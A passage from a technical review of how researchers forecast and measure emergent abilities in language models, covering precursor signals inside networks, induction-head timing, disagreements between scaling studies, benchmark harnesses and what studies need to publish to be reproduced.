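| 3 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.51 | −0.43 |

Average performance doesn't change until the fourth model, but performance on the hard questions starts to recover at the third. Misleading wording can cause the initial decline. One hard MMLU question asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to an option that would be right without the negation, and 0.18 to the correct one. A slightly better model may give the wrong option an even higher probability before a larger one learns to handle the negation.

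Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the point of emergence. It sorts the questions into three groups by those models' average scores, fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group and a parabola to the hard group, and extends both curves to larger models. It then averages the two curves and converts the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same smaller models. In a test on 56 models from many families, the method predicted the rise on MMLU, which an ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models missed. On arithmetic, the sigmoid gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration.

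This is weaker evidence than a forecast fixed in advance. Wu and Lo chose the cutoff (about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU) by eye after seeing the jump, and chose the polynomials after seeing the two trends. Higher-degree polynomials forecast badly. On MMLU, the standard version also failed when they fitted it only to models below about 2 × 10²² operations. A parabola that has turned upwards keeps rising, so the method would predict improvement for any task where scores on hard questions had begun to recover. Three tasks without a jump didn't show the opposing trends, but performance on them improves steadily, so they don't test what the method would predict for an ability that never appears.

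The sorting may also create part of the pattern. Suppose no model below the cutoff knows any answers, but the middle-sized ones guess more confidently than the others. Questions that these models happen to guess correctly will tend to end up in the easy group, and the rest in the hard group. The easy curve will then rise and fall while the hard curve falls and rises, even though no model has learned anything. Sorting the questions with half the models and plotting the scores of the other half would help test this.

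*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups questions by how their scores change across a series of small models. Questions in the same group should then follow similar curves, which makes each group's scores easier to extrapolate to larger models.

### Progress measures inside the network

Researchers can also look for changes inside a model that come before any change in its answers. The clearest example comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly succeeds on new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

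By examining the trained network, they found that it treats each number as a rotation, like the hand of a clock with 113 hours. To add two numbers, it combines their rotations. It does this at five rotation speeds, which Nanda and colleagues call key frequencies, and its output for each possible answer c depends on terms of the form:

cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is a key frequency, and the term is largest when c is the correct remainder. This led to two progress measures. Restricted loss is computed from only the part of the output that uses the key frequencies. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with that part removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory.

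| Training epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The model had been developing a method for adding for about 8,000 epochs before its performance on new examples improved. Performance then improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method.

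These measures couldn't have served as a warning, because computing them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the transition will happen. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) instead uses oscillations in the loss early in training, which a researcher can observe before grokking happens, to predict whether a network will grok, but not when.

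Baherwani and colleagues found a related bottleneck in the Pythia language models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with an ability into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that those patterns were what it lacked. But choosing the heads required the later checkpoint, so this method also works only in hindsight.

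### The local learning coefficient

A more general measure doesn't require knowing what the model is learning. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much a model's parameters can change before its loss rises. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the current minimum, then for small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with a loss of at most ε fill a circle whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can change freely, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = 0.5. A lower λ means more parameter changes leave the loss unaffected, which makes the model simpler in this sense. For real networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on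 average.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the plateaus in the curve, which came at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. The model learned which token tends to follow another in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. During the third and fourth, it formed induction heads, which make B more likely to be predicted after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

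The coefficient can reveal a change that nobody was looking for, but researchers then have to work out what changed. It doesn't detect every new ability, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to appear as separate stages. They smoothed the whole curve before finding the plateaus, so their method analyses a run after it has finished. They don't report how early a monitor could recognise a boundary between stages, or how often a boundary appears without a new ability.

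### Distances between output distributions

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, look for abrupt changes in what a model writes, without deciding which answers are correct. One of their measures is the total variation distance between two sets of output probabilities, p and q:

Distance = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum covers every possible text x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. Most of their experiments use a related distance with the same range to compare the average distributions on each side of a point. A peak in this distance marks a possible transition.

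As a demonstration, they gave models the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers in place of T. For an instruction-tuned version of the Mistral model, the distance peaked clearly around 42. The base models had no peak there, which suggests that their answers didn't depend on whether the number was larger than 42.

However, a large distance doesn't always mean a new ability. If a model moves 75% of its probability from one wrong answer to another, the distance is 0.75, the same as if it had moved to the right answer. When Arnold and colleagues used a bare number as the prompt, the distance for the Pythia models peaked between 2020 and 2021. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two.

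They also compared Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. With short prompts such as "I" and "?", the distance peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. But each peak came from a single checkpoint with unusual outputs, which almost returned to normal afterwards, so the peaks didn't mark lasting changes in behaviour. Averaging six checkpoints on each side reduces the effect of such outliers, but researchers must then wait for six later checkpoints to confirm a transition.

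### Forecasting when a model will learn to copy

Induction heads are a good test case because researchers know how they form. An attention head in an early layer first learns to record which token came before each position, and a later head then uses that information to copy. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a formula could predict when this happens from the training settings alone:

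Updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. A developer can make this forecast before training begins, but the formula gives the same prediction for every random seed.

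Howe set out to predict the differences between seeds. He trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. He counted a model as copying once its advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats (making the right token about seven times as likely) at two successive evaluations. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

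The alarm went off when the score for a previous-token head reached 0.10. The table compares this precursor with a rule based on training loss. Howe chose the loss rule's threshold in hindsight to give that rule the best possible result.

| Rule | Rank correlation with the onset of copying | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |

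Both rules put the seeds in almost the same order, but the loss rule triggered when the jump was already under way. The precursor triggered with about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the event still remaining. Howe used 15 of the seeds to set the width of the forecast interval, then tested it on the other 15. The intervals were 300 steps wide and covered all 15 events. A single interval covering every event in the 30 runs would need to be 1,750 steps wide.

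Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on data with no repeated passages, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None set off the alarm. He then finalized the rule and committed it to a public repository before testing it on new training runs. The rule covered all 10 events in a wider model with less repetition in its data, and 9 of 10 in a different artificial language.

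Howe then tried to make the rule fail. He designed a language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repeated text, so a model benefits from a previous-token head whether or not it can learn to copy. In this language, the precursor alone gave false alarms in all 10 runs in which he had blocked copying. He replaced it with a rule that also required an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the blocked runs, and in 10 ordinary runs it ranked the onset times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

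The fixed lead of 975 steps also did not hold. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and event by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the event, with a range from 74% to 90%. From this he derived a new rule that places the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. The event fell within that range in all five new runs, which used a learning rate he hadn't tried before.

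This rule works across more settings but is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,400, it gives an interval from about step 5,990 to 7,340. This width of 1,350 steps is more than three-quarters of the whole spread in the original 30 runs. Precise forecasts for individual seeds therefore still require calibrating the rule on runs with similar settings.

### What is missing for frontier models

Howe's experiments cover one ability in very small models. He also found that the previous-token head appeared before copying in larger public models from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. In OLMo 2, the head had formed after 1 billion training tokens, when the model still couldn't copy, but the next checkpoint he used was at 21 billion tokens, so it's unclear how much earlier the head formed. The gap is also unclear in the repeated Pythia runs, because copying appears at about step 1,000 and the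 checkpoint before that is at step 512.

The largest gap is that most abilities that worry safety researchers, such as finding software vulnerabilities, have no known precursor. Howe used induction heads, a precursor that researchers had already studied for years. Methods that don't require a known precursor have a poor record so far. In 466 grokking runs, one of Howe's general-purpose probes appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a test that he had specified in advance. The probe had mainly been detecting his changes to the training method.

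Frontier developers usually train one large model, so they also lack negative cases, meaning matching runs in which the ability can't appear. Howe suggests creating such runs by removing the data that an ability depends on or by restricting the architecture. Developers could do this with small models, but they would then need evidence that the false-alarm rate carries over to large ones. His grokking experiments give reason to doubt that it would, because a monitor that combined several signals gave more than 10,000 steps of warning under the usual training method, but its median lead fell to zero when he changed the method.

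A low false-alarm rate may still be too high when developers monitor many abilities. Howe's best rules gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.7%. Suppose a developer monitors 200 abilities, ten of which will appear during training. At a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, a monitor that caught all ten would also give about 17 false alarms for the other 190.

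How early a warning comes also matters. If Howe's 84% figure held for a large model, and a dangerous ability appeared on day 60 of training, the warning would come about nine days before that. That might be enough time to pause the run, but probably not to develop new safeguards. Forecasts from smaller models can give warning before the large run starts. For abilities that the smaller models don't yet show, the best result so far is from Snell and colleagues, who forecast an ability's appearance at up to about four times the compute of those models.

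## Why do studies of the same ability disagree?

A forecast from one set of small models is useful to other researchers only if they find the same trend when they repeat the experiment, and often they don't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell.

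### What the 39% figure measures

The scores come from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted the models' scores against how badly they predicted held-out text, then sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve. A task counted as predictable if its curve was close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as:

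y = a·e^(cx) + b

Here y is the score, x is the measure of prediction error, and a, b and c are constants to fit. On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse as models improved (inverse scaling), changed direction (nonmonotonic), improved with a lot of scatter (noisy), showed no trend (trendless) or followed a sigmoid (breakthrough). Lourie, Hu and Cho give no numerical cutoff for a close fit, so another team might sort some tasks differently, especially those between noisy and predictable.

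Only the breakthrough group resembles emergence, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are emergent. The percentage also depends on the size of the models. If a task is too hard for all 104 models, its curve will look trendless even if larger models would do well. Gadre and colleagues had dealt with this by keeping only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. They predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on these tasks to within one percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of its compute. They also warned that individual tasks can be hard to predict, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

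Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all tasks, the 95% interval for the predictable share would run from about 26% to 54%. An irregular curve may also be predictable by other means. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to forecast a model's later scores from the early part of its training run. The network's mean absolute error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of a standard logistic formula. But the method needs the start of the run it is forecasting, so it can't replace a forecast from smaller models.

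Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. When the number of training tokens per parameter stayed fixed, accuracy Q followed a simple law in compute C:

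−log Q = A/C^α

This has the same form as the earlier formula for exact match. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance became zero:

Q′ = (Q − chance)/(1 − chance)

After correction for guessing, a score of 30% on a four-option test becomes 6.7%. A scaling law fitted to smaller runs predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

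Krajewski and colleagues excluded from these fits every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. Excluding them makes sense for forecasting an ability that small models already show. But it removes the flat part of the curve, so a good fit to the remaining points can't show whether someone could have predicted the rise from models that scored at chance.

### The same ten tasks in two studies

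Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared the results of Gadre's team with those of the DataDecide models, which other researchers had tested on ten of the same tasks. They chose 200 DataDecide checkpoints, with between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on the same text as the other models, since a different validation text can reverse a comparison. They highlight three tasks whose curves differed:

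| Benchmark | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Regular improvement |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Visible trend | No apparent trend |
| MMLU | Improvement | Improvement, with a different shape and amount of noise |

Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the missing BoolQ trend to the narrow range of loss that the DataDecide checkpoints covered. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points for each unit that loss falls, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between loss and accuracy is −0.93. If the losses have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the correlation weakens to −0.45, and the same slope is hard to see.

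Truong and colleagues also found no BoolQ trend in the DataDecide models, but they attributed this to the questions being too similar in difficulty. Both explanations could be right, because when questions are about equally hard, scores change mainly as models pass that level of difficulty, and a narrow range of models can easily fall entirely above or below it.

The reversal on CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because the studies used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples, and Gadre's team gave the models fewer answer options. The number of options alone can change whether a model appears to have an ability. A model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 28% with five options and 32.5% with four. If a researcher counts an ability as present at 30%, the model has it only on the four-option test. Researchers would have to change one difference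 at a time to find out which one reversed the trend.

### Poorly tuned small models

Before training a model, developers choose its hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and the number of text sequences in each update. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how thoroughly researchers have to search for good settings before a scaling law for loss becomes visible. They fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million.

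| Configurations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Law still too unclear to estimate |
| 64 | Law visible but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Small models need a longer search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such configuration is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

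If researchers search equally hard for good training settings at every model size, small models end up further from their best performance than large ones. The scaling curve then tends to be too steep, and an ability that depends on loss may seem to be missing from small models that could have learned it with better settings. Two teams could also disagree about the same ability because one searched longer.

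Thorough tuning is feasible at this scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues estimate that one training run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four fitted sizes would take about a third of the compute of that one large run. But extrapolation has limits even with thorough tuning. Separate estimates of the scaling law agreed near the data and diverged further away, because small models provide little information about the level at which loss will stop falling.

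An influential early disagreement about scaling also came partly from training settings. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the amount of training data should grow as the parameter count to the power 0.74, so a model ten times as large needs about 5.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla team found in 2022 that such a model needs about ten times as much. According to Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, later researchers traced most of the gap to the learning-rate schedule, other hyperparameters and the choice of which parameters to count. Yet when Lourie, Cho and colleagues counted parameters in six ways, every method gave a reasonable scaling law. The counting method may affect how compute should be divided between parameters and data more than it affects whether a scaling law can be found.

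### Training on the test task

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this preparation "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Examples include adding question-and-answer material to the pretraining data and choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. Unlike leaking the test, this doesn't require the model to see the actual questions.

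"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. To correct for differences in how much the models had already trained for these tasks, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, they found no significant difference between older and newer ones.

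The correction also changed where the jump appears. Like Snell and colleagues, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted a flat line followed by a slope, but they plotted performance against the logarithm of compute rather than against loss. The table shows the correction's effect on the older models' MMLU results.

| | Before fine-tuning | After 64,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at which accuracy starts to rise | About 10²² operations | About 6 × 10²⁰ operations |
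| Pythia model of that scale | 6.9 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| Fit of a straight line in log compute (R²) | 0.63 | 0.95 |

With fine-tuning, the ability appeared with about a seventeenth of the compute, and the curve was closer to a straight line. Both measurements used accuracy, so the metric doesn't explain this change. Without fine-tuning, the sharp rise remained even with the Brier score.

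Much of the gap between older and newer models on MMLU seems to come from the answer format. When the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of asking for a letter, the newer models lost their advantage. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which testers usually score by answer text, the gap appeared only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

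This can make two model families give opposite results. On MMLU, every Pythia model scored at chance, so a study of Pythia alone would find no benefit from scale. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models, whose pretraining data included instructions and responses, did much better. After equal fine-tuning, both families followed similar trends, as did Meta's Llama 2. Training data may also help explain the regular curves that Krajewski and colleagues found. Their training mixture was 10% mathematical reasoning data and 15% code, and their benchmarks included mathematics and programming problems.

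But fine-tuning changes what the test measures. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, as well as prepare it for the format. The corrected score measures what a model can do after a fixed amount of preparation, which is useful for comparing model families but may differ from what the released model can do. The method also needs a lot of relevant examples, which many tasks lack.

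### Prompts, answer formats and answer keys

Changing the form of a question can change the result even for a single model. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tests the same facts in several formats during one model's training. The table shows when the model could first handle each format.

| Format | Training step |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence or filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
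| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negated question | 868,000 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | A later stage of training |

A study that used sentence completion would detect the ability after about a twelfth as much training as a study that used negated multiple choice. Some of this gap reflects a real difference in skill, because a negated question also tests whether the model understands the negation. But completion, open questions and ordinary multiple choice require much the same knowledge, and the amount of training needed before the ability is detected still differs by up to 41% among them.

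Results also depend on how much help the prompt gives, as when a single solved example changed GPT-3's accuracy at addition. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) varies this help systematically by adding hints to benchmark questions. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of hinting, even for models that score near zero on the original questions, and adding hints has a similar effect to using a larger model. Studies that give more help therefore tend to find an ability in smaller models. By measuring the effects of hints and scale together, researchers can use models that score zero on the original test to forecast accuracy without hints.

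Errors in the answer key can hide an ability that a model has. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked the questions, reference solutions and model answers in six benchmarks. They corrected wrong solutions and repaired or removed flawed questions. On a set of very hard physics questions, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7%, averaged over four attempts. Part of the gain may come from removing questions, because the corrected score covers only those that remained. Researchers who required 50% accuracy would have judged the ability absent using the original set and present using the corrected one.

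### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of test setup

With AI agents, testers must also choose a harness, the software that connects a model to a task and manages its memory and actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of simple games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested four frontier models without a harness in March 2026, and they scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

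In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's harness, it scored 99.9% (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). More reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the standard run used maximum reasoning effort and the other used only high effort (EconoTimes, 2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness. It reached 100% only with an adapter for OpenAI's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

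A graph of these scores would show a sharp jump that looks like emergence, but over time rather than with scale. The models come from different developers and generations, and they may differ in size, training data and reinforcement learning. The test setup also changed between March and September. To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, testers would have to run the March models with the September harness, or GPT-6 Astra without a harness.

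The same model can score very differently depending on its harness. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while studying three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that such harnesses work for particular games but don't measure general ability, so it excluded them from its official ranking.

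The metric itself adds a jump in scores. The score for each completed level is the number of actions a capable person needed divided by the number the model used, with the result squared, up to a cap. The foundation also stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the person needed.

| Model's actions compared with a person's | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 0% (stopped early) |
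| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 2.5 times as many | 16% |
| 1.25 times as many | 64% |

A model that halves its actions at each step would improve at a constant rate, but its score would rise by 4, 12 and then 48 points. A scaling study would therefore need to report completed levels and action counts as well as the final score, even if it used the standard harness throughout. It would also need several models from one family that differ only in scale.

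### What others need to repeat a study

Many scaling studies don't publish enough for others to find the cause of a disagreement. Of 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 described how the models were trained, but only 28 described how the curves were fitted. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or checkpoints.

Different fitting code can produce different scaling laws from the same data. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) cites evidence that the fit can depend on the optimisation algorithm, how errors are penalised and the starting values for the constants. Another team tried to reproduce one of the Chinchilla fits but could not recover the published law, and found that the Chinchilla paper's claims didn't match its description of the method.

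The following materials would let other researchers check most of the causes of disagreement:

| Material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from every model size | Run new tests and measure loss on another text |
| The output for each question, with the probability of each option | Apply another metric, check the answer key and calculate sampling error |
| Exact prompts, answer options, harness and software versions | Repeat the same test |
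| Seeds and results for all runs, including failed ones | Separate the effect of scale from luck in training |
| Hyperparameters tried at each size | Check whether small models had a fair chance |
| Fitting code, starting values and excluded points | Reproduce the curve and test other choices |

Studies of commercial models usually can't meet this standard. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish scores for coding agents with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling method. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers publish no figures on how much of a test appeared in the training data, and outsiders can't measure this without access to the data. Developers could publish those figures, along with prompts and outputs, without releasing the model itself.

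Researchers have already used open records to find one error. Lourie, Hu and Cho discovered that the software Gadre's team used had contained wrong answers for SocialIQA, one of the ten shared tasks. A public log from the earlier study listed version 0.4.0, and the software's developers had corrected the answers in version 0.5.0. Lourie, Hu and Cho could therefore leave SocialIQA out of their analysis rather than attribute its odd curve to the models.
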